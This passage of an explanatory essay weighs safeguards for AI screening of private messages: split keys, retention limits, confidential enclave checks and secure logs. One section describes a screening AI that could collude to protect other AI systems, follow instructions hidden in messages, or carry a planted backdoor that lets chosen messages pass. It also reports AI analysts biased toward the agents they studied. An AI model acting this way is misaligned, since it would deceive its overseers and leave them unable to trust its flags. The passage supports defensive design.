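In a method called Shamir's secret sharing, a computer draws a curve that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. It then gives each keyholder a different point elsewhere on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, any two points are enough to find the key, but one point reveals nothing about it. A parabola takes three points, so any three keyholders could unlock a message together. The keyholders might be a court, the data protection authority, an opposition party, a university and a civil liberties group.

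If each keyholder independently has a 10 percent chance of giving in to improper pressure, the chance that at least three of the five do so is about 0.9 percent. But if one government can appoint or threaten all five, they may give in together. Keyholders in other countries would be harder to pressure, although few states would let foreigners decide whether to open their citizens' messages.

Split keys protect only stored messages. The classifier has to read each message before the system encrypts it for storage, so the keyholders do not control what the classifier looks for unless they must also approve changes to its rules.

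Short retention limits how far back anyone can search. The Texas official searched a month of camera records. If Flock had deleted them after a day, the search would have shown only where the woman had been in the past day. But investigators may need months of messages to recognise a slow plot. An operator can reduce this conflict by deleting harmless messages quickly and keeping the record of its own staff's searches for years. A government that seized the system could stop the deletions, but it could not recover messages that were already deleted.

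### A check that reveals only a verdict

Confidential checking would let an AI read private data and report only the answer to an agreed question. It could help with one of the hardest cases for screening, in which agents split a dangerous DNA order among several suppliers. The check might work like this:

1. Five suppliers agree on a question: do any recent orders combine into a listed dangerous sequence?
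2. Each supplier sends its orders, encrypted, to a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot read.
3. The chip produces an attestation of which program and which question it is running. The suppliers check this before they release the keys to their data.
4. The AI compares the orders and reports either "no match" or the numbers of the matching orders.
5. The program deletes the data.

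The suppliers would not see one another's customers, and no employee could browse the orders. Researchers have built parts of such a system, but a national version would need secure hardware and a very reliable AI. Customers who received a wrong verdict would also need a way to challenge it, which is difficult if nobody may see the evidence.

Even brief answers can reveal a lot. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one person from the world's population. The operator would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as their content. Whoever chose the questions could still ask for the names of people organising a strike, which would be all a secret police force needed.

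### Whether the screening AI can be trusted

A society that screens messages because it does not fully trust AI would depend on another AI to do the screening. If reviewers see only what this AI flags, it controls what they know. It could fail if training gave it goals its developers did not intend, leading it to protect other AI systems. It could also fail if a developer, government or thief secretly altered it, or if it followed instructions hidden in a message. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face inquiry had already shown a bias toward the agents they studied.

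Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it a hidden weakness that no practical amount of outside testing will find. Anyone with the secret key can then make the classifier give the wrong answer by slightly changing any input. In a screening system, this would let a favoured group's messages through even if the classifier passed every outside test.

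Operators can still reduce the risk. They can limit the AI to two outputs, "flag" and "pass", so that it cannot contact or punish anyone. They can use two models from different developers and have people read a random sample of what both pass, although such a sample would rarely contain a real plot. A small, simple model is less likely to have plans of its own but more likely to miss a subtle plot. Attestation can show that the approved model is running, which protects against a later substitution but not against a model that was already faulty when the auditors approved it.

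### Logs worth stealing

A central log of a society's messages would be an extremely valuable target for spies and blackmailers. Plotters who gained access could also see what the system had flagged and what it had missed. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from an agency that had strong reasons to protect them. Surveillance companies can also expose data through simpler mistakes. WBUR reports that a researcher and a news site found at least 60 of Flock's AI cameras that anyone on the internet could access without a password. Strangers could watch live video, download a month of recordings and reach the cameras' settings.

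Audits, warrants and expiry dates do not stop thieves, but short retention leaves less data to steal, and split keys prevent a thief from reading stored messages without enough of the keys. Keeping the logs in many separate organisations would also limit the damage from any one theft, though some would have weak security. Investigators would then need something like the suppliers' confidential check to find a plan spread across several logs.
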